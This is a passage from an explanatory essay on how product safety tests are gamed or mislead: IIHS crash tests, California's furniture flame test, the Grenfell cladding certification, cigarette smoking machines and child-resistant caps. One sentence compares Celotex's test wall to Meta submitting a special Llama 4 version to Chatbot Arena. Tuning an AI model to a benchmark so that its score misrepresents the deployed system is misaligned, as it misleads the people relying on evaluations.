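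Member states or the European Parliament can still object to the freeze. From 2030, the Commission plans to update the utility factors regularly using data on real driving. Díaz and colleagues propose a broader correction that could start as early as 2027. A carmaker whose gap grew would face a lower CO₂ target in later years, so fitting a bigger battery would no longer help it meet its target if drivers didn't charge the battery.

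## Crash tests: one side strengthened, then both

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, has crashed new cars and published the results since 1995. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. No law requires carmakers to earn a good rating, but buyers look up the ratings, and IIHS gives the best cars its Top Safety Pick award. In 2012 it introduced a difficult new test on the driver's side only. Four years later it crashed the passenger side of cars that had done well, which came close to testing directly whether carmakers had reduced the risk to people in the car or only improved the test result.

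### A quarter of the front end

By 2012 almost every car had a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test, the moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier that crumples. Drivers of these cars were still killed or seriously injured in frontal crashes, and in about a quarter of those crashes only the front corner had hit something, according to *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023).

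The small overlap test imitates such a crash. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with only 25% of its width. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. IIHS explains that a car's main crush zones, which absorb energy by crumpling, are in the middle half of the front end, so the barrier misses most of them. The force goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. The crash often pushes the wheel back into the footwell. The car also slides sideways, so the driver's head may miss the airbag.

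After the crash, engineers measure intrusion, meaning how far the car's structure has moved into the space where people sit. They also read the dummy's sensors and check how the dummy moved, because a person of a different size could be injured by something the dummy narrowly missed.

A carmaker could in principle tune a car to this one crash. In *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test*, Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues (2013) ran 16 crashes with three midsize models, against barriers and other vehicles. One model did best in every type of crash, which suggests that designs that pass the chosen test also help in similar crashes. But the three models were designed before the test existed, so the results don't show whether a car tuned to the test would do as well in those other crashes.

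### The first redesigns

Claims Journal (2012) reported that only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested earned a good or acceptable rating, and that the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 were among the four rated poor.

Carmakers responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after a redesign. All the redesigns reinforced the cabin, and some added parts that help the car glance off the barrier. Intrusion fell by 6 to 45 cm, but the risk of injury rose in three models. A stiffer cabin slows down more abruptly, and a car that glances off throws the driver further sideways, so both need better belts and airbags. A test that measured only intrusion would have counted all eight redesigns as improvements.

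### Seven SUVs hit on the other side

In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings on the driver's side. The table gives the results from *Small overlap gap* (2016).

| Model | Do the two sides look alike? | Intrusion compared with the driver's side | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Similar | Good |
| Buick Encore | Yes | Almost identical | Acceptable |
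| Honda CR-V | Yes | Slightly more | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Substantially more | Acceptable |
| Subaru Forester | Yes | Substantially more | Marginal |
| Nissan Rogue | No | 10 inches (25 cm) more | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | No | 13 inches (33 cm) more | Poor |

Only the Tucson earned a good rating. The pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off, and the RAV4's door came open, which could let a passenger fall out. The RAV4 had also rated poor on the driver's side in 2013. Toyota raised that rating to good by 2015 without making the same improvements on the passenger side, according to *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*, a news report archived by News Sniffer.

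The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off, but IIHS suspected that their makers had used thicker or different material on the driver's side. Neither a buyer nor an engineer inspecting the car could have found such a difference without crashing it.

Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car. The small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be normal variation between crashes. The Encore lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. But none of these explanations would account for an extra 13 inches of intrusion.

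IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the right side, where their drivers sit, so carmakers with global sales had to strengthen both sides for it. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had hit only the left side. The RAV4 was weak on the right in that type of crash. This fits the idea that the tests shaped the design, although the RAV4 may also have done better in the moderate overlap test because that test is easier to pass.

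Carmakers had a good reason to start with the driver, since every car has one and the passenger seat is often empty. IIHS had encouraged this if it meant improving more models sooner. The stronger left side did protect drivers better. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and buyers had no way of knowing that a good rating did not cover the passenger seat.

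### One pickup, two cabs

Ford made a similar choice with the 2015 F-150 pickup, adding parts to the front frame of the crew cab, which has four full doors, but not to that of the smaller extended cab. IIHS usually tests only the best-selling version of a model, and it planned to test the crew cab. After people questioned whether the extended cab was as safe, it tested both (IIHS 2015). The crew cab earned a good rating. The extended cab was rated marginal overall and poor for structure, and the crash pushed parts of its footwell back 10 to 13 inches.

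IIHS's chief research officer, David Zuby, said Ford had added them to earn the rating and the award. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the crew cab because that version made up 83% of the model's retail sales, and that the other versions would follow in 2016. The two explanations are hard to separate, because IIHS tests the best-selling version for much the same reason that Ford gave for fixing it first. Ford kept its promise on the extended cab, which had the same "wheel blockers" on its frame in 2016 and earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150*.

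### Rating both sides

IIHS published its first official passenger-side ratings 16 months after the SUV study, and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (2017), and none was rated marginal or poor for structure. These cars were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so comparing the two groups does not measure how much carmakers had improved. But many of the cars had better passenger airbags that seemed designed for this test and for one the government was considering.

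Progress was slower among some SUVs and pickups. Gray (2018) reported in Fortune that the Ford Explorer and Jeep Grand Cherokee were rated poor on the passenger side. Of the 11 pickups that IIHS had rated by 2019, five were marginal and the Toyota Tundra was poor, according to Automotive World. By 2023, however, nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. When the driver's-side test began, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating on that side.

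IIHS's *Small overlap front* explains that since 2024 the two results have formed a single rating equal to the lower one, so a carmaker can no longer make up for a weak side with a strong one.

The motoring journalist Kelsey Mays reported that IIHS considered choosing at random which side to crash in the small overlap test, as it did when choosing which side of the roof to crush in its roof-strength test. A carmaker that strengthened only one side would then face a 50% chance of a test on the weak side. This option was cheaper because it needed only one crash per model, but half of the models strengthened on only one side would still pass.

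### Harder tests for cars that already pass

Once nearly every car passes, a test gives carmakers little reason to improve further. In the institute's side-impact test, which dates from 2003, 97% of 2016 models earned a good rating. Brumbelow, Mueller and colleagues reported that most serious injuries in these cars came from crashes that struck the car farther forward than the test does or pushed its side in more deeply.

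Evidence also suggested that better results would save lives even among cars that passed. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world*, a study of driver death risk, found that 10 cm less intrusion at the pillar between the front and rear doors was associated with a 30% lower risk. Most of the test's measurements predicted deaths even though at least three-quarters of the cars already met the "good" limit for them. A higher pass mark would therefore probably help here, unlike in the invented example of fixes A and B.

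In 2021 IIHS raised the weight of the barrier that strikes the car from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds, and its speed from 31 to 37 mph. A moving object's energy is proportional to its mass times its speed squared, so the new test has

(4,200 × 37²) / (3,300 × 31²) ≈ 1.8

times the energy of the old one. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new side test* (2021). All 20 had been good in the old test.

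The moderate overlap test had a gap much like the one on the passenger side. Its only dummy sat in the driver's seat, and carmakers improved belts and airbags in the front but not in the back. The back seat had not become more dangerous, but in cars from 2007 onwards, belted people there had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in front, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023).

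In 2022, IIHS added a second dummy to one of its crash tests, seated behind the driver and the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old. The first 13 midsize SUVs tested all did well by the old front-seat criteria, but under the new ones only four were rated good and six were rated poor. For 2026, both of the institute's awards require a good rating in this test. Even so, 63 vehicles had won an award by March, up from 48 a year earlier, none of them a minivan (IIHS, 2026).

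Some fixes are small. IIHS reports that Hyundai changed the rear belt buckles of its Palisade SUV in November 2025, and that only vehicles built after that qualify for the top award. It will take years of crash data to show how much the new buckles help real passengers.

### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

Researchers have had enough time to compare ratings from the original tests with deaths on the road. The table shows how much lower a driver's risk of dying was in better-rated cars than in cars rated poor.

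| Test | Crashes counted | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Left-side crashes | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Moderate overlap | Head-on crashes with a similar vehicle | 46% | Not given | Not given |
| Small overlap, driver's side | All frontal crashes | 12% | 11% | 5% (not statistically significant) |

The small overlap figures come from Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. They divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes and adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved.

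The 12% is probably an underestimate of what the redesigns achieved in the crashes they were meant for, because federal databases can't separate small overlap crashes from other frontal ones. Suppose that small overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths, and that the rating makes no difference in the rest. The reduction in small overlap deaths would then have to be

0.12 / 0.25 = 48%

This figure is rough, since a stronger cabin may also help in other frontal crashes. The results for the acceptable and good ratings differ by one percentage point, so there is little sign that moving from acceptable to good saved many drivers.

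These comparisons all involve cars that people chose to buy. Cautious drivers may prefer well-rated cars, and those cars may have other safety features. The side-impact study reduced one of these problems by including only cars with side airbags, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011). An earlier study of the moderate overlap test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars, but not in every group of vehicles.

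Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated the total benefit. According to IIHS (2026), improvements in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, including 28,697 in frontal crashes and 18,224 in side crashes. The calculation compares what happened with what would have happened if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. This credits the tests with improvements that carmakers might have made anyway, for instance to meet federal standards, but even a tenth of the total would be more than 4,800 lives.

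IIHS values the lives saved at $538 billion and compares this with the $600 million it received from insurers, a nearly 900-fold return. That ratio leaves out what carmakers and their customers paid for stronger cars. Both the ratio and the main death-risk figures come from IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its tests work.

### Why IIHS could close the gap quickly

IIHS could change its test without legislation, whereas the EU needed legislation before it could require road testing of emissions. IIHS also didn't need the carmakers' cooperation to discover the problem. It buys cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't send it a specially prepared one. Checking the passenger side took one more crash per model. Because IIHS publishes ratings by model, Toyota had to answer for the RAV4 in public. Crash records then helped IIHS find where people were still dying, such as in the back seat.

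IIHS's funding probably helps too. Unlike the polluting plants that paid their own auditors in Gujarat, the insurers that pay for IIHS save money when crashes injure fewer people.

IIHS doesn't run every crash test itself, so it is less independent of carmakers than this suggests. From the start, a carmaker whose model was rated good on the driver's side could submit video and data from its own passenger-side crash, which IIHS checked, and IIHS also ran occasional audits. Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), the passenger-side test is the only crash test that a manufacturer with no IIHS record may run itself, and only after IIHS has rated the driver's side good. IIHS accepts no manufacturer tests for the updated moderate overlap rating. Where it does accept them, it destroys the detailed data once it has decided on a rating, so outside researchers can't check the rating against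 that data.

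## Fire tests for furniture and for building cladding

IIHS crashes complete cars, but from 1975 California tested a sofa's parts separately for fire safety. The state's rule, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), required the interior foam to withstand an open flame for 12 seconds (Chemical Insights, 2022). The foam was tested without the fabric that would cover it in a sofa.

The California Bureau of Household Goods and Services, which oversees the furniture rules, points out that TB 117 set a performance level and did not prescribe any material. In practice, manufacturers had little choice, because the foam was tested bare and a fire-resistant cover or a protective layer under it could not help the foam pass. They could pass by mixing flame-retardant chemicals into the foam, which was cheap enough that many treated all the furniture they sold in the United States.

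The usual choice was PentaBDE, a mixture of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs). According to *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*, the United States and Canada used about 46,000 metric tons of it between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture. In one sofa more than 20 years old, it still made up about 4% of the foam's weight, which would be 400 g in a sofa with 10 kg of foam.

The test probably determined how much flame retardant manufacturers used, as well as their method of fireproofing. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture*, a study of British furniture, notes that flame retardants cost much more than the foam they protect, so manufacturers are unlikely to add more than they need to pass.

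### Burning whole chairs

When a chair catches fire, the cover usually burns first. By the time the flames reach the foam, they are much bigger than the test flame, so a dose of flame retardant chosen to resist it may make little difference.

Tests of full-size chairs support this. In its 2012 tests, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission found that treated foam gave no practically significant advantage over untreated foam against an open flame. A fire-blocking layer between the cover and the foam helped much more. *Flame Retardants in Furniture Foam* (2011), a review by Babrauskas, Blum and colleagues, had already found no measurable fire-safety benefit from TB 117.

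Larger doses of flame retardant can help. In 1988 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, burned rooms of treated and untreated products, including chairs, and found that the treated ones would have given people 15 times as long to escape. But those products contained far more flame retardant than ordinary Californian furniture. Britain's furniture rules are stricter than California's were, and its treated furniture is harder to ignite. But when McKenna and colleagues (2018) burned sofa beds, the British ones gave off more toxic smoke, and smoke causes most fire deaths.

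A federal test for mattresses uses a different protocol. *New Thinking on Flame Retardants* explains that since 2007 testers have applied gas burners that imitate burning bedding to the mattress, which may not release heat at more than 200 kilowatts. Some makers responded by wrapping the foam in a barrier material, which helps the mattress pass because testers burn it with the barrier in place. Makers no longer had to put flame retardants in the foam to pass, but some barriers also contain them, so the test did not end their use.

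California had a test for finished furniture, Technical Bulletin 116, but according to the California Bureau of Home Furnishings, the standard was voluntary and enforceable only if a maker labelled its furniture as complying.

### Chemicals in the dust

PBDEs don't bind to the foam, so they escape into house dust, which people swallow and breathe in. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* reports that Americans had up to ten times as much PBDE in their bodies as Europeans. Zota and colleagues (2008) found higher levels in Californians than in other Americans, as one would expect if California's test was responsible.

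Laboratory and animal studies have linked various PBDEs to cancer, hormone disruption and harm to the developing brain. The evidence in people is also worrying, though it comes from comparing people with more and less exposure, who may also differ in other ways that affect the results. Lam and colleagues (2017) combined studies of mothers and children and estimated that a tenfold increase in exposure during development was associated with a 3.7-point lower IQ.

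American industry phased out PentaBDE in 2004, but the foam still had to pass the same test, so makers switched to other flame retardants. Stapleton and colleagues (2012) analysed foam from 102 American sofas and found flame retardants in 85% of them. In sofas bought after the phase-out, the most common was chlorinated tris, which makers of children's pyjamas had stopped using in the 1970s over fears that it caused cancer.

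### Who defended the test

The companies that sold flame retardants had an interest in keeping TB 117. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that presented itself as a coalition of fire professionals and others, had only three members: the chemical makers Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL. A burn surgeon working with the group had told California legislators about a baby who died in a fire on a cushion without flame retardants, but the newspaper could find no such case.

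Industry representatives also used the 1988 study to defend the treatment of household furniture, although the products the study tested were much more heavily treated. Its lead author, Vytenis Babrauskas, told the *Tribune* that they had misused his work.

Tobacco companies had helped too. Cigarettes start many furniture fires, and in the 1980s the companies faced demands for cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them. They preferred a debate about fire-resistant furniture and cultivated fire officials who would argue for such furniture. A flammability test for furniture gives cigarette makers no reason to redesign their product.

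### Putting the cover back on

California replaced the open-flame test with TB 117-2013, which tests whether a lit cigarette makes furniture materials smoulder. According to CFFA, a trade body, the standard covers four components: cover fabrics, barriers, fillings, and the decking that supports loose cushions. The tester assembles them into a small model of a seat, so the foam is covered. A cover fabric fails if, for example, the model is still smouldering after 45 minutes. The maker can then use a different fabric or put a barrier under the original one.

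The change became mandatory in January 2015, after Chemtura had sued to block it and lost. The Vinyl Institute's *How is California Lowering Furniture Fire Safety?* (2014) objected that foam no longer had to pass any open-flame test. This is true, and a sofa that resists a cigarette may still burn fiercely if a candle falls on it. But the old test had done little to reduce that danger either, at least in tests of whole chairs. An open-flame test of complete furniture, like the one for mattresses, would have answered the objection better. Congress instead made California's smoulder test the national standard from 2021.

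*Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring* concludes that the revision eliminated the need for flame retardants in Californian furniture. The fall in their use is harder to measure. Cooper and colleagues (2016), at Duke University, screened 1,141 foam samples that members of the public had sent in and found flame retardants in about half. The earlier study of sofas found them in 85%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the Duke samples included other products and furniture of all ages. More recent measurements would not isolate the effect of the test, because California banned most flame retardants in new furniture from 2020.

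Britain is a rough comparison because it kept its own ignition tests for furniture fillings. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure* reports that British house dust has some of the world's highest concentrations of flame retardants, and that current American and EU rules do not encourage manufacturers to add them to fillings.

### How Britain tested cladding

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with insulation and panels. The panels were aluminium composite material (ACM), two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast.

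Makers of such products could use several fire tests, which differed greatly in what they burned.

| Test | What the laboratory burns | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| BS 476 Parts 6 and 7 | Small pieces of a material, exposed to heat or flame on the surface | The material's surface, which can earn the British rating "Class 0" |
| EN 13823, the "single burning item" test | Panels about 1.5 m high, fixed in a corner as they would be on a building | The product with that method of fixing, towards a European class such as B |
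| BS 8414 | A complete wall system at least 8 m high | Only that combination of materials, assembled in that way |

BS 8414 is the most realistic test. A stack of wood burns in an opening at the foot of the wall, imitating a fire that has broken out through a window. Sensors measure the temperature 2.5 and 5 metres above the opening. Under the usual criteria, the complete wall system fails if the temperature at the upper sensors rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. Official guidance let builders put combustible insulation on a building over 18 metres tall if the system had passed.

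The small surface tests had much the same weakness as TB 117. In 1997 an earlier ACM panel with a polyethylene core achieved Class 0 results. That test applies heat to the aluminium face, but in a building fire heat can reach the plastic through cut edges and folds. The government had evidence of the danger by 2001, when ACM panels that met Class 0 burned violently in a large-scale test. The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire criticised the government for neither publishing the result nor tightening its guidance.

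### Arconic and Test 5B

Arconic, which made the Grenfell panels in France, sold them as flat sheets. A fabricator then either prepared the sheets for riveting to a frame or, as for Grenfell Tower, folded them into "cassettes" that hang on hidden rails.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes two tests that a French laboratory ran for Arconic on the same day in December 2004. In Test 5A, riveted panels achieved results consistent with European class B. Test 5B used cassette panels, and the laboratory had to stop it after 850 seconds because they were releasing heat at a rate of more than 400 kilowatts.

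Arconic said that Test 5B was a rogue result, and the protocol included a way to check. A laboratory normally averages the results from three specimens, but if the average misses the standard, it can test two more and drop the highest and lowest of the five results. For example, if the limit is 120 and the first three readings are 90, 100 and 200, the average is 130, a fail. If the next two are 95 and 105, the laboratory drops 90 and 200, and the average of the rest is 100, a pass. If Test 5B had been a fluke, testing more specimens would have shown it, and Arconic could have obtained its certificate honestly. Arconic ran no more cassette tests at the time and told customers that the panels were class B however they were fixed. No later test of the polyethylene panels before the fire met class B.

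Even the pass was doubtful, since Claude Wehrle, an Arconic technical manager, wrote in a 2016 email that the company had got it by "arranging" the system. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry could not establish exactly how the company had done this, but noted that the test used an air gap of at least 50 mm behind the panels, while later tests used a more realistic 20 mm.

Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, to sell to British housing projects. On the application form, the BBA asked for all relevant test data from the previous three years, which included Test 5B, and the contract required Arconic to disclose any data it had. When the BBA asked about the polyethylene version in May 2007, Wehrle sent only Test 5A, calling it "the fire reaction certificate for our product". The Inquiry concluded that he had deliberately and dishonestly misled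 the BBA. An Arconic executive accepted that Test 5B would probably have stayed secret if the fire had not happened.

Arconic rejects the findings. It maintains that it sold a legal product that was safe to use as a building material, and that it did not mislead any certifier, customer or member of the public.

### Celotex and Kingspan

Celotex made most of the insulation on the tower, a plastic foam called RS5000. A wall containing it failed a BS 8414 test in early 2014. For a second test that May, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards near the temperature sensors, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards. Celotex then marketed RS5000 as suitable for buildings over 18 metres tall, which the Inquiry called a dishonest scheme to mislead the market.

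Celotex's fix for the fire test is more like Meta's submission of a special version of Llama 4 to Chatbot Arena than like Volkswagen's emissions software. Celotex and Volkswagen's engineers both knew how they would be tested, and Celotex knew where the sensors would be. But Celotex's fix existed only in the test wall, unlike Volkswagen's software, which was also in the cars that customers drove.

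Even without the hidden boards, the marketing would have been misleading. A BS 8414 pass applies only to the complete wall tested, and The Independent reported that the Inquiry found Celotex had "deliberately" put this in the small print. Celotex responded that it had since improved its process controls, quality management and marketing, and that the system described in its marketing had passed later tests without the added boards. Those tests suggest the wall could have passed without the boards in the first place, but customers in 2014 had no evidence of that.

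Kingspan's K15 made up only about 5% of the insulation on Grenfell, but the Inquiry found that Kingspan had created a false market for such products from 2005. A wall containing K15 passed BS 8414 that year, and Kingspan used this one result to sell K15 for tall buildings regardless of the rest of the wall. It also changed how it made K15 but kept relying on the test of the old version. Walls with the new version failed tests badly in 2007 and 2008. Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 test report until October 2020.

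Kingspan admits to "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in its British insulation business, according to Shares' *Kingspan claims vindication with latest Grenfell Inquiry report*, but stresses that the Inquiry did not find that these failings caused the fire. Kingspan argues that the ACM panels were unsafe with any insulation, and says it knows of no system using them that has passed BS 8414. The panels were the main cause of the fire's spread, but this does not excuse how Kingspan sold K15.

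### The laboratory and the certifiers

These schemes worked only because outsiders failed to check them or went along with them. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran the Celotex tests, and the Inquiry found that its staff had been complicit in the misleading one. A laboratory that advises customers on how to pass is in effect helping to design the products it is supposed to judge, and the Inquiry found that BRE staff had given such advice to both Celotex and Kingspan.

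The French report on Test 5A stated that class B applied only to riveted panels, and the BBA had that information when it issued a certificate covering both fixings in January 2008. Its project manager told the Inquiry that he considered the fixing irrelevant because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory. But a panel in that form is never installed on a building and cannot be put through the European test. Arconic had pressed for this narrow description of the product, and the BBA generally let clients decide what it would assess.

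Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, issued certificates for both insulation products without properly checking the makers' claims. The national accreditation service, UKAS, was supposed to supervise certifiers such as the BBA, but the Inquiry found that its assessments were not rigorous enough. The makers paid for the tests and certificates, much as Gujarat's plants paid their own auditors.

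### A bad test and a hidden result

A furniture maker could follow TB 117 honestly and still sell a sofa that was no safer in a fire and that released harmful chemicals. Surprise inspections, independent laboratories and full disclosure would only have confirmed that the foam passed, so only a different test could have led manufacturers to choose a different mitigation.

Better disclosure could have made a large difference at Grenfell. Test 5B had already burned the panels in cassette form and shown the danger. If the BBA had seen the result, it would have had strong grounds to refuse a certificate for cassettes. But the cladding case also involved a bad test. Dangerous panels could pass Class 0 without any cheating, and disclosure would not have fixed that.

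Even a genuine pass is less informative when makers can hide failures. Suppose half of all wall systems are safe and half are dangerous, and that a safe one passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If every maker gets one attempt, 83% of the systems that pass are safe. If makers can try up to three times and report only a pass, nearly all the safe systems pass, but so do 49% of the dangerous ones, and the share of passing systems that are safe falls to 67%. A buyer who knew the number of attempts could allow for this.

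### Reform since the fire

The government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes in 2018 and extended the ban to hotels and hostels in 2022. It removed Class 0 from its guidance for England in March 2025. For those buildings, the ban is a stronger response than improving the test would be, because a manufacturer can't get a combustible panel onto the wall by arranging a favourable test result.

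Reform of testing itself has been slower. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) estimates that current product rules cover only about 37% of the market. It proposes a general safety requirement for the rest and several changes aimed at the failures described above:

- Every body that tests or certifies construction products would need a licence from the national regulator and have a legal duty to act in the public interest.
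- The regulator would oversee UKAS.
- Makers using certification schemes would have to reveal that they had run tests, and give the certifier any information that might affect a certificate's validity.
- The regulator could demand relevant test results for any product.
- The government would build public testing capacity, for enforcement and research.

Companies and individuals who broke the rules could face unlimited fines or prison.

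The disclosure rule resembles the clause in Arconic's contract with the BBA, which did not work. Criminal penalties and a regulator that can demand the data should make this rule harder to ignore. The duty to reveal that a test took place is particularly useful, because a certifier that knows about the test can ask for the result and judge for itself. If makers had to share only what might affect a certificate, someone in Wehrle's position could again decide that a bad result was a fluke and leave it out.

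Most of this is not yet in force. The white paper's consultation closed in May 2026, and the government has since published its response. The changes need new Acts of Parliament and detailed regulations. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government aimed to introduce the regulations for the general safety requirement by the end of 2026 and bring them into force in late 2027, more than ten years after the fire. Tresham reports that a planned single construction regulator will eventually take over responsibility for products.

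Nobody has yet faced trial over the fire. Police have sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). One of the organisations is the housing ministry, which is also in charge of the reforms.

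## Cigarette machines and child-resistant caps: leaving the user out of a test, or putting the user in

How people use a product affects the harm from cigarettes and pills much more than it affects how a wall panel burns. A safety fix can also change how people use the product. For example, smokers puff harder on a weak cigarette, and parents leave a stiff cap off a pill bottle. The American test for cigarettes used a machine in place of the smoker, while the test for medicine caps uses children and adults.

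### The smoking machine

In 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, told cigarette makers that they could state a brand's tar and nicotine levels if they measured them by one standard method. Most public health officials at the time believed that less tar would mean less lung cancer. According to the FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2008), the method was meant to let smokers compare brands, not to reproduce how people smoke.

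The machine takes a 35 ml puff lasting two seconds, once a minute. It stops 23 mm from the end of an unfiltered cigarette or, on a filtered one, 3 mm before the paper that wraps the filter. Tobacco industry researchers chose the puff's size and timing arbitrarily in the 1930s, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001). The average cigarette sold in the United States yielded 21.6 mg of tar by this method in 1968 and 12.0 mg in 1997.

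Some design changes lowered the machine's reading without necessarily lowering what a smoker inhaled. Faster-burning paper meant fewer puffs, because the machine took only one a minute. A longer wrapper around the filter made the machine stop sooner, although a smoker could still burn the tobacco underneath.

The most important change was a ring or two of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that dilutes the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, so when it draws on a filter with 83% ventilation, the puff is 83% air. The tobacco could stay much the same. Several brands with a nicotine reading of 0.1 mg contained 8.7 to 11.2 mg, compared with an average of 10.2 mg for American brands.

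### How smokers got the nicotine back

Most smokers smoke largely for the nicotine, so they compensate for a weaker cigarette. In a simple model, if a share *d* of each puff is air, a smoker who wants as much smoke as in an undiluted 35 ml puff has to take a puff of

35 / (1 − *d*) ml

Marlboro Lights had 23% ventilation, so a 45 ml puff was enough to make up for the dilution. Smokers already puff about that much. Across 32 studies, they averaged 43 ml per puff and 34 seconds between puffs, or about twice the machine's intake per minute. The extra puffing brings in more tar along with the nicotine.

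At 83% ventilation the formula gives an impractical 206 ml. Smokers of these very weak brands can instead cover the holes, which are only 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end. Covering them with the lips more than tripled the carbon monoxide that smokers took in from Carlton, a brand rated at 1 mg of tar. Covering them with the fingers made no difference with Marlboro Lights. Researchers disagree about how often smokers cover the holes. One team found signs of covering on 58% of 135 discarded filters from weak brands, while an industry study of 900 British smokers' filters put the figure at 15%. For the most popular light brands, bigger and more frequent puffs probably explain most of the compensation.

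Cigarette makers knew about this. A 1978 industry document, which described filter holes as a "marketing opportunity", compared them with porous paper, which also dilutes the smoke. A smoker can get more smoke from a cigarette with filter holes by puffing harder, but with porous paper, puffing harder mostly draws in more air. So although both designs could lower the machine's reading, only the paper was likely to lower a smoker's intake much.

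Companies chose the ventilation holes partly because of the test and partly because smokers gave up brands that actually delivered less nicotine. They also studied filters that removed particular toxins, and a palladium treatment that reduced cancer-causing substances in the smoke. The National Cancer Institute argues that companies couldn't advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones were dangerous. These changes would also have done little to lower the tar figure, which measures the amount of tar, not its toxicity.

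### What happened to lung cancer

Early studies suggested that the new cigarettes helped, since people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands had less lung cancer than other smokers. But between two large American Cancer Society studies, run more than 20 years apart, smokers' lung cancer risk rose while tar readings fell sharply. The increase remained after researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had smoked. The National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that 50 years of design changes had brought no public health benefit.

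The early studies may have been misleading because people who choose low-tar brands often worry about their health and may be more likely to quit. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which misses the harm from any extra cigarettes people smoke because they switched to a weaker brand.

Some later evidence is more favourable to filters. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*, a 2012 study sponsored by Philip Morris, pooled earlier results and found a 31% lower risk of lung cancer in people who had smoked only filtered cigarettes than in those who had smoked only plain ones. This is weak evidence about ventilation, because a filter can trap some tar without any holes. The reduction was also smaller, and not statistically significant, for adenocarcinoma, a type that often grows in the outer parts of the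 lung.

Adenocarcinoma has become more common relative to other lung cancers since filtered cigarettes became widespread. *Diagnosing Lung Cancer*, a medical review, describes one hypothesis, that smokers inhale filtered cigarettes more deeply and draw the smoke further into their lungs. The US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, and called the evidence implicating ventilated filters suggestive. If ventilated filters did contribute, a design change that lowered the machine readings also made cigarettes more dangerous.

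The FTC proposed changes to the test in 1997, but cigarette companies argued for keeping it. In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its guidance and told advertisers to stop implying that it approved of the method. The four major American manufacturers objected, and one warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose whichever method suited its brands. A single method prevents that, but the FTC's could rank two brands differently even when smokers got the same dose from both.

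### Testing a cap on children and adults

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 covers medicines and household chemicals. It requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) sets out how to test for both.

The children are 42 to 51 months old and take the test in pairs, in a familiar place such as their nursery school. They have five minutes to open the package, and may talk, watch each other and bang it on the floor. If either child hasn't opened it, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children for the first five minutes and at least 80% for all ten.

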